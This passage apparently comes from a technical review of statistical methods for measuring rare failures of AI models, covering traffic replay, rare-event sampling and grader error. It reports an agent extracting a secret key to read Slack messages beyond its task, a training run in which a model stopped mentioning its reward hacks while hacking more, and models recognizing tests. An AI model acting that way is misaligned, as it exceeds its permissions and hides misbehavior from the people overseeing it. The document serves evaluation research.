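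The same card forecasts only 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 85% below the figure in the other card. Most of that difference probably comes from the new way of measuring, because OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it replayed both models with the new system. The replay comparison is more reliable because it measures both models the same way.

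That comparison found two statistically significant changes in harmful content. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if it had less than a 10% chance of arising from noise, and did not adjust for testing many categories. Even if none of ten categories had changed, about one would count as significant by chance.

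OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations to check the environment. The median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. Some of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance.

### Traffic that the replay leaves out

The ChatGPT replays by Williams and colleagues leave out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as the business customers, temporary chats and file attachments mentioned earlier. They also leave out OpenAI's employees, traffic from other companies' apps that use OpenAI's models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

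These omissions could matter for safety. Someone planning a crime may be more likely than other users to refuse to share data or to choose a temporary chat, which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history. If the omitted conversations are 20% of the total and fail twice as often as the rest, the true prevalence of failures is 0.8 + (0.2 × 2) = 1.2 times the forecast. If they fail ten times as often, it is 2.8 times the forecast. Replaying more conversations doesn't correct this error, because the omitted ones are never sampled.

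The way people use models also changes after the replayed conversations took place. People may bring harder or riskier tasks to a more capable model, and news events, school terms and new connections to other software all change what they ask. The forecasts worked reasonably well from one GPT-5 model to the next, but Williams and colleagues caution that this is no evidence they would work after a sudden jump in capability.

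### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or a real user. It labeled 5.38% of real conversations and about 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of traditional tests.

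The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabeled came from people casually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Being able to spot a test when asked is different from considering the possibility unprompted. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in only 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests.

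None of the six groups was a hard-case set drawn from real conversations. OpenAI says its tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem. If so, a developer can oversample risky conversations from a log without making the test easier to recognize, because the advantage comes from using real conversations, not from sampling them uniformly.

Newer models may be more likely to recognize that a replayed conversation is a test. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, though those came from a mix of models. On a broader measure, which counts any reasoning about grading or monitoring, the rates in the replay and real use were almost identical.

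### Replaying coding sessions

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay because the agent may run hundreds of commands that edit files, query databases or contact other computers. The developer can't let an untested model run such commands on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the responses that the commands would have produced. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. To test the imitations, they showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. If the imitation were perfect, the judge would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them.

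OpenAI grades misaligned behavior in these sessions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI found level 3 behavior in 0.01% of replayed sessions for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and found no level 4 behavior. The replay for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an increase in level 3 behavior, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using the model. This is some of the best evidence that replays can work for agents.

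OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring software flagged Astra at level 3 or above in 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol in 73 (0.135%), a fall of 53%. In one flagged session, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed awareness of being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

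Here, a mitigation's effect would be visible without oversampling. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 0.135% to 0.063% takes about 30,000 random tasks per model, and OpenAI had nearly twice that many. The levels can't be compared across all three releases because OpenAI revised its scale and expanded the list of behaviors it tracks.

### Testing with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. OpenAI researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer models and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

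Old conversations from WildChat were surprisingly useful for predicting a new model's behavior. Across 19 categories, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within about 11-fold of the actual rate. Replaying the conversations also exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a behavior nobody had seen when the conversations were written, at close to its real rate. In a separate analysis of three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

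Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The largest loss was in detecting concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning may be the only sign that the model had doubts.

WildChat works badly for tasks that involve tools. In the six categories most closely tied to such tasks, including false claims about completed work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Weighting these conversations can't make them represent long coding sessions. Weighting might help with ordinary chat if developers published each topic's current share of their traffic, because outsiders could then weight the topics' failure rates accordingly.

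Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Anthropic researchers had also ranked 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Either a model's behavior in ordinary conversations partly predicts its behavior in dangerous ones, or common faults such as factual errors dominate both scores.

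The second explanation seems more likely. A severe failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about once in each model's sample, too rarely to affect its rank. OpenAI's judge might also favor OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll got nearly the same ranking with a different judge, o3, but that is an OpenAI model too.

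## Failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test

An ordinary test can miss a failure because people seldom send the prompts that lead to it, or because the model fails on a given prompt only once in thousands of answers. Oversampling helps with rare prompts, but testers usually collect only a few answers to each one, so they can still miss a rare answer.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

A prompt's failure probability is the chance that a new answer to it shows the target behavior. Prevalence also depends on how often people send the prompt:

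Prevalence = sum over prompts of (share of use × failure probability)

Suppose a model fails on a certain prompt once in 10,000 answers. An evaluator who tries the prompt ten times has about a 99.9% chance (0.9999¹⁰) of seeing no failure. If users send the same prompt a million times, the model will fail about 100 times.

Two kinds of rarity can produce the same failure rate in a stratum. In the chatbot example, where 0.01% of ordinary conversations fail, each conversation might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, or one in 10,000 might always fail while the rest never do. The developer can find out which by running the failed conversations again. If they fail every time, the developer can find other failures only by testing more prompts. If they don't, collecting more answers to the same prompts also works.

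Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that low failure probabilities are common on harmful requests. They put 313 such requests to five small open models, first recording the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then drawing 10,000 random answers to every request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
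|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be grading errors. If the automated grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one in 63% of sets of 10,000 harmless answers. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the grader is usually more reliable than that.

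### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

A developer may want to know whether any prompt will reliably make a model fail once it has received far more prompts than a test can hold. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
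3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: ln(share) = a × score + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set the share to 1/n, which gives a score of −(ln n + b) ÷ a. Convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. The largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

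Under this formula, ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in a million answers (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast failure rate is about 1 in 460 (10⁻²·⁶⁷) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents, with 100,000 requests for each. In most experiments they measured the chance that a Claude model would give one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest such chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

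Forecasts were less accurate across all their settings, which used as few as 100 requests to forecast the risk over up to 90,000. While 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was about 50-fold, so some must have been off by far more than that. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

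Forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of about 1.5-fold, when Jones and colleagues drew real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful instructions. The average error was about the same for multiple-choice questions on seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying data out of the company's control, in cases where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what it does when it can act.

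The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of prompts, but real users find new uses for a model, and attackers adapt to its answers.

Even if the source stays the same, a small test can miss the most dangerous kind of prompt. A random sample of 1,000 conversations with the invented chatbot has a 37% chance of containing no high-risk ones. The ten highest scores would then come from borderline conversations. If these all have failure probabilities close to 1%, the forecast for a million conversations will also be close to 1%, even though about 1,000 of them are high-risk and fail 20% of the time. Forecasting each stratum separately avoids this mistake.

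### Drawing answers from a model that fails more often

In early work on such small probabilities, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small model's top choice for the next word would be one particular word when the input was random. They used importance sampling over prompts, which an earlier section covered. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search often found no input that produced the rarest words, so the estimate was zero. An alternative that recombined the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate rare events, which is usually the less dangerous error in a safety test.

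Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and apply importance sampling to the answers. They draw answers from a second model that fails more often, then correct for the difference:

Estimated failure probability = average over the second model's answers of (outcome × probability under the tested model ÷ probability under the second model)

Suppose the tested model fails once in 10,000 answers. A second model fails half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the tested model to give each failing answer. If the second model gives 500 answers, about 250 fail, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The tested model's estimated failure rate is then 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the tested model instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

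Angell and colleagues make the second model by altering the tested model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They then bring it closer to the tested model by blending the two models' next-word probabilities and by having the tested model finish each answer after the first several words.

On the 313 harmful requests, the method's estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, though each was tested with only 20 prompts.

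This check covers only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues excluded requests that produced no failures in the larger sample, and some of their estimated failure rates are far too low to check this way, including one of 5 in a trillion. Even with ten failures in 10,000 answers, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

A precise estimate of the failure probability for one prompt is also a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests in ordinary ways, 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. One rewording raised Phi-4's estimated failure probability from about one in a million to 19%. With a fixed budget, it is therefore usually better to estimate the failure probability roughly for many wordings than precisely for one.

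### How the correction goes wrong

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The correction for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If the tested model is 5% more likely than the second model to choose each of 200 tokens, the answer's ratio is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and that one answer can dominate the estimate.

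The problem can stay hidden because the second model rarely writes the answers with the largest ratios, so they seldom appear in the sample (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

Suppose the tested model fails on a prompt in two ways, each once in 20,000 answers. The second model fails in the first way half the time but in the second way only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 500 will almost always contain only the first kind of failure. The ratios will look steady, but the estimate will be half the true value. About once in 200 samples, the second kind will appear with a ratio of 5, and the estimate will jump to 100 times the true value. The estimate is therefore right on average over many samples, although almost every one of them gives a wrong answer.

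Blending the models token by token gives weaker protection than the defensive mixture described earlier. If half of the blend comes from the tested model, the ratio for one token can't exceed 2, but the ratio for 20 tokens can reach 2²⁰, about a million. The defensive mixture combines complete answers instead. If a fifth of them come from the tested model, the ratio can't exceed 5 at any length, although fewer of the answers then fail.

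Yang and colleagues train the second model to fail more often while penalizing it for drifting from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the simplest events, in which a certain token appears, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in 10 million, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2, an old and very small model, about 95% of estimates for these very rare events were within a factor of 16 of the truth. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that a mitigation has halved a risk.

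The method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes repeated small edits to an answer and accepts or rejects each one. In a comparison test, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the second model altogether. Their method, which comes from physics simulations, draws every word from the tested model but spends more effort on answers that seem to be heading toward failure:

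1. Start many answers to the same prompt, say 1,000, and give each a weight of 1/1,000.
2. After a few words, sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Copy answers in small groups and drop some in large ones, until every group has about the same number. Divide each group's total weight equally among its answers.
4. Let the model continue, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers are complete.
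5. Add up the weights of the answers that fail.

For example, two of the 1,000 answers might start to sound dangerous. Their combined weight is 0.002, so the method might turn them into 100 copies with a weight of 0.00002 each. If five copies go on to fail, they add 0.0001 to the estimate.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped. But bad grouping makes it less precise. Their best versions group answers first by the model's internal activations and later by a grader's score for the text so far.

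Angell and colleagues tested their method on a small story-writing model that continued one opening with a toxic story about 12.4 times per million. Each estimate used 14,336 continuations, and the table summarizes repeated runs. The method's efficiency is calculated from the spread of its estimates across those runs.

| Method | Average estimate (per million) | Spread between runs (per million) | Efficiency compared with ordinary sampling |
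|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.2 times |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.4 times |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.2 times |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 16.7 | 37.2 | 0.6 times |

Even the best version was only twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and the spread of its estimates was larger than the probability it was estimating. The reference figure of 12.4 comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it is too uncertain to rank methods with similar averages.

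On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the gain depended on how rare the failures were. For a disinformation request on which the model failed 2.6% of the time, the spread in the estimated failure rate was 0.5 percentage points, about what 1,024 ordinary answers would give. For a request about illegal goods on which it failed 0.25% of the time, the spread was 0.07 points, compared with about 0.16 for 1,024 ordinary answers. This second result comes from only five runs.

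Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when a developer changes the definition of failure after the test. Liu and colleagues loosened their definition of a toxic story so that the true rate for one opening rose from 44 to 289 per million. From the answers already drawn, one version of their method estimated 285 per million. Angell and colleagues' method estimated 121, because its steered model had concentrated on answers that met the old definition.

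### Comparing methods on a billion answers

The methods are hard to compare because researchers usually test them on different behaviors and rarely know the true probabilities. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *PosteriorBench*. They drew 50 million answers to each of 20 WildChat prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and used them to build 21 tasks. Each task pairs a prompt with a behavior that a simple text search can detect, such as profanity or a Chinese character. The behaviors range in frequency from 1 in 100,000 answers to 1 in 10.

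A method must produce the behavior in at least 10% of its answers, and those answers should resemble the ones in which the original model shows it. Xun and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero for a perfect match. It determines roughly how many answers an accurate estimate needs:

Answers needed = e^D ÷ share of answers that show the behavior

On one profanity task, a model fine-tuned on real examples had a D of 3.1, while the original model with a specially chosen instruction had a D of 25.1. If a quarter of the answers contain profanity, the fine-tuned model needs about 90 answers and the original model needs more than 300 billion. When Xun and colleagues had enough answers by this rule, the median estimate was about 7% too low. When they had too few, most estimates were too low, and the error grew with the number of answers still needed.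 A developer who stops too early will therefore usually conclude that the model is safer than it is.

None of the methods gave accurate estimates with little compute. Adding an instruction took little compute, but its estimates were still off by 20- to 90-fold on average, and using more compute barely helped. Steering met the 10% requirement on 12 of the 21 tasks. Its success depended mostly on the behavior, as it always worked for profanity and never for mentions of goblins. This dependence may help explain why Angell and colleagues got much better results from steering than Liu and colleagues did.

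Fine-tuning on real examples gave the best estimates, but they were still off by a factor of about four on average at the largest budget, about 4 million model runs per task. Counting failures in 4 million ordinary answers would be more accurate, because even a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear about 40 times, for a standard error of 16%.

Every method did even worse on an extra task with longer answers than on the main tasks, partly because mismatches accumulate as the text gets longer. In that task, the small model told users to kill themselves in about 1 in 4,500 answers to an ordinary question about how to succeed in life. An explicit instruction never produced the behavior often enough to pass.

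### Combining rare answers with stratum weights

A prompt's failure probability doesn't measure how often people send that prompt. Angell and colleagues' 313 requests are all harmful, and another model wrote the requests that Jones and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 answers to a certain kind of prompt. If one message in 10,000 is of this kind, there will be about 25 failures a day, but if one in ten is, there will be about 25,000.

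To estimate prevalence, a developer can draw prompts at random from each stratum of a real log and use the stratified estimator as before, but replace each pass-or-fail outcome with an unbiased estimate of the prompt's failure probability. How much this helps depends on whether the risk of failure is spread across many prompts or concentrated in a few. Suppose every ordinary conversation with the chatbot has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and importance sampling makes each answer in that stratum as informative as ten sampled normally. With the Neyman allocation of 10,000 prompts, the standard error of prevalence falls from 0.012 to about 0.006 percentage points. If instead one ordinary conversation in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do, importance sampling over answers gains nothing in that stratum, because it doesn't make the sample more likely to include a conversation that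 fails.

The two sets of weights also multiply. Each ordinary conversation in that sample represents 121 conversations. If the developer draws one answer to each, a single failing answer with a ratio of 5 counts as 605 failures per million, more than the chatbot's true total of 488. The developer should check how much of the estimate comes from its few largest weights and draw more answers to the prompts with those weights.

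Most of these methods also require access to the model's internal activations or its token probabilities, which outsiders usually lack. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend the method to whole conversations with a simulated user, but the correction would then multiply together the ratios for all of the model's replies, making it less stable.

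A developer testing a mitigation may already have a suitable second model in the version without the mitigation. That version fails more often and, if the mitigation is a modest change, writes otherwise similar answers. By the earlier formula, detecting a drop in failure probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes nearly 11,000 answers per version. The developer could instead grade answers from the old version and calculate how likely the new version is to write each failing answer. This would show whether the mitigation suppresses the old failures. It would probably miss any new kind of failure that the old version almost never produces, so the developer should also draw answers from the new version.

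## Errors in grading, weights and confidence intervals

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the grader is right, but graders miss some real failures and flag some harmless responses. Recall is the share of real failures that a grader flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. A grader that misses one failure in ten lowers the measured failure rate by a tenth. Flagging one harmless response in a thousand would triple the measured prevalence for the invented chatbot.

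### Why false alarms matter most when harm is rare

The measured rate depends on both kinds of mistake:

Measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of items are violations and the grader has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The grader correctly flags 0.09% of all items and wrongly flags another 0.0999%. The measured rate is therefore about 0.19%, which overstates the true rate by 90%. If only 0.01% of items were violations, the measured rate would be about 11 times the true rate. False positives can add many times the true rate to the measurement, while missed violations can subtract at most the true rate itself.

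False positives also hide improvement. The table shows the measured effect of the chatbot's mitigation when the grader has perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Conversations | True rate, before and after | True reduction | Measured rate, before and after | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0488%, 0.0338% | 31% | 0.149%, 0.134% | 10% |
| High-risk | 20%, 5% | 75% | 20.08%, 5.10% | 75% |

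The fall in percentage points is still almost exactly right, because false alarms raise both measured rates by about the same amount. But they also add noise, so detecting the fall on random traffic would take about 990,000 conversations per model instead of 288,000. In the high-risk stratum, real failures far outnumber false alarms, so the grader's mistakes have little effect.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

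Rearranging the formula gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

True rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For the chatbot before the mitigation, this is (0.1488% − 0.1%) ÷ (100% − 0.1%), or 0.0488%.

The correction works only if recall is higher than the false positive rate and both figures describe the current grader, averaged over current real-world traffic. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.02% of harmless replies in ordinary conversations, 1% in borderline ones and 5% in high-risk ones, which comes to about 0.04% over all traffic. A developer who checked equal numbers of conversations from each stratum and forgot to weight the strata by their share of traffic would get about 1.8%, and the corrected prevalence would be negative.

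To avoid this, Dobi and colleagues weight the labels from Pinterest's random human checks the same way as the rest of the sample. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but corrects it when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between machine and human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. In the chatbot example, the false positive rate is two thirds of the measured rate.

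The correction would still leave the chatbot estimate too imprecise to be useful. The Neyman sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about eight false alarms from the ordinary stratum, each with a weight of 121. Their number varies by chance, which triples the standard error of the prevalence estimate to about 0.037 percentage points. The developer must also estimate the false positive rate. If people checked 10,000 random harmless replies to do this, the combined standard error would be about 0.048 percentage points, as large as the prevalence.

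Having people review every response the grader flags would be far better. The sample should contain only about 93 of these, and removing the false alarms brings the standard error back to about 0.012 points. The review would not catch failures the grader missed, so at 90% recall the result would be about 10% too low. Measuring recall in the ordinary stratum is much harder because real failures are rare there. A developer would probably have to test the grader on known failures from elsewhere and assume it does equally well on ordinary conversations.

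Pinterest reviews flagged items more selectively. When prevalence rises suddenly, it relabels the same items and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to policy experts. Dobi and colleagues note that most false alarms are borderline material, so an inflated rate may still reflect a worse experience for users. They still count these items as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the written policy.

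### When a grader treats two models differently

False alarms cancel out of a comparison between two models only if they are equally common for both. This was not the case in OpenAI's hard-case set for hate, where the share of responses marked as failures rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed the increase to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations.

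OpenAI suspected a similar problem when it replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations and GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often. Removing personal details from the conversations may have caused false alarms, possibly more often for one model than the other.

Recall can also change, and the mitigation itself may cause the change. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run concerned reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from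 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks rose from 100 to 126. A grader that relied on the written reasoning would find 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so it would report a 10% improvement even though hacks had increased by 26%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the training pressure caused the drop in mentions.

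A developer should measure the grader's recall separately for the model with and without the mitigation. The people who supply the correct labels should judge the model's actions rather than its explanation of them, because the mitigation may have changed the explanation.

Recall may also be lower for new kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents had 97.6% recall on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had rated at severity level 3. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of such cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, so they could miss many cases of an unfamiliar kind. With only 21 transcripts, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 13% even if it had caught them all.

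Replacing the grader can change the results more than replacing the model under test. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and its false positive rate was 6 points higher.

### How much human labeling an automated grader saves

A developer with a limited budget for human labels could use the labels to measure failures directly or to measure a grader's error rates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared the two options using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each of eight models graded the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs of grader and graded model. Using the grader would have required fewer human labels than a simple random audit for only six pairs, and about a third fewer for the best pair. On a second test, which used images, no pair saved any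 labels.

High agreement with the correct labels didn't guarantee that a judge would reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as auditing directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right almost as often. A judge's usefulness depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

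These comparisons favor the judge somewhat, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test it on. For harm as rare as the chatbot's, the same formula implies that a grader with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would require about twice as many human labels as a direct random audit.

Using the human labels for both purposes works better. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine a small set of responses labeled by both people and a model with a much larger set labeled only by the model. They jointly estimate the failure rate and the model's recall and false positive rate by finding the values that make all the labels most probable. With few human labels, this can produce implausible error rates, so they restrict recall and the false positive rate to ranges calculated from the human labels.

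This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods, in tests on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from an older model. Dividing responses into strata by the judge's confidence increased the reduction to about 23% on the toxic comments and just over 30% on the unsafe answers. A 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error only about 16% smaller. The gains were largest with few human labels. With many labels, the restrictions can increase the error, because a wrong range causes a bias that more data doesn't remove.

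Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, an error in estimating the false positive rate matters more than an equally large error in estimating recall. At the chatbot's prevalence, it matters about 2,000 times as much.

Their formulas also give a limit on how much a grader can reduce the variance when its error rates are unknown. Even if it labels an unlimited number of extra responses, the variance falls by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. For the grader with perfect recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, the maximum reduction is 33% on random traffic but 99.5% in the high-risk stratum. So a developer could rely mostly on the grader for high-risk conversations and use most of the human labeling on the others.

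### Auditing in two stages

Choi and colleagues also simulated audits in which people check only some of a model's answers. They sorted GPT-5.5's answers into strata by the model's stated confidence and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum received the same number of labels and 2.46 points when each received labels in proportion to its size. Neyman allocation with perfect knowledge of the strata had an error of 2.41 points. Equal allocation did badly because most answers fell into a few large strata, which then received too few labels.

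Real auditors don't have that perfect knowledge, so Choi and colleagues describe a two-stage design:

1. Check a small pilot from each stratum. They use 10 answers.
2. Estimate the stratum's rate as (failures + ½) ÷ (answers checked + 1). The extra half prevents an estimate of zero.
3. Divide the remaining labels by Neyman's rule, using these estimates.
4. Estimate the number of failures in each stratum as the failures found in the pilot, plus the second-stage failure rate multiplied by the number of answers outside the pilot.

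Pooling the two stages in step 4 can bias the result. Suppose 5% of responses in a stratum fail and the pilot contains 20 responses. If the pilot finds no failures, the auditor checks 20 more; otherwise, the auditor checks 180 more. A pilot with no failures then makes up half of the pooled sample, while a pilot with any failures makes up only a tenth, so the pooled rate would average about 4.3% instead of 5%.

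The unbiased estimate makes little use of the pilot. In a stratum of 19,000 conversations, a pilot of 20 determines only about 0.1% of the result, so the pilot should be no larger than planning requires.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the measured-rate formula applies to them too. If they wrongly flag one harmless reply in a thousand, they inflate the chatbot's measured prevalence as much as the automated grader did. Choi and colleagues point out that one label per answer is generally not enough to determine the true rate when the reviewers' reliability is unknown. Repeated labels or expert review can help. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers scored about 3 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

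### Outdated shares and heavy weights

Outdated stratum shares bias an estimate, whereas an outdated risk score only makes it less precise. Suppose high-risk conversations have grown from 0.1% to 0.4% of the chatbot's traffic, at the expense of ordinary ones. Without the mitigation, prevalence would now be about 0.109%. A developer who still used the old shares would get 0.0488%, less than half the true value. Adding prompts wouldn't correct this error, and the confidence interval wouldn't account for it. The developer should therefore calculate the shares from the same period as the conversations.

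Effective sample size may not fall when a risk score becomes outdated, so it is an unreliable warning. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a badly degraded score reduced the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 0.8%, but Kish's effective sample size rose slightly. They recommend also tracking the number of violations found.

Even with the right shares, one failure can dominate the result. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Waymo, a self-driving car developer that tests new software on simulated drives based on real ones. Machine learning models choose which events people review, and each confirmed event receives a sampling weight.

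In one Waymo example, reviewers confirmed 38 events of one kind, all with small weights, for an estimated rate of 231. (Waymo rescaled the figures for confidentiality.) They also confirmed one event of another kind, with a weight about 25 times the average of the other 38. Including it raised the estimate to 385 and widened the 90% interval from 149–472 to 226–2,060. That event might have been a rare accident of sampling, or the models might have scored many similar events too low.

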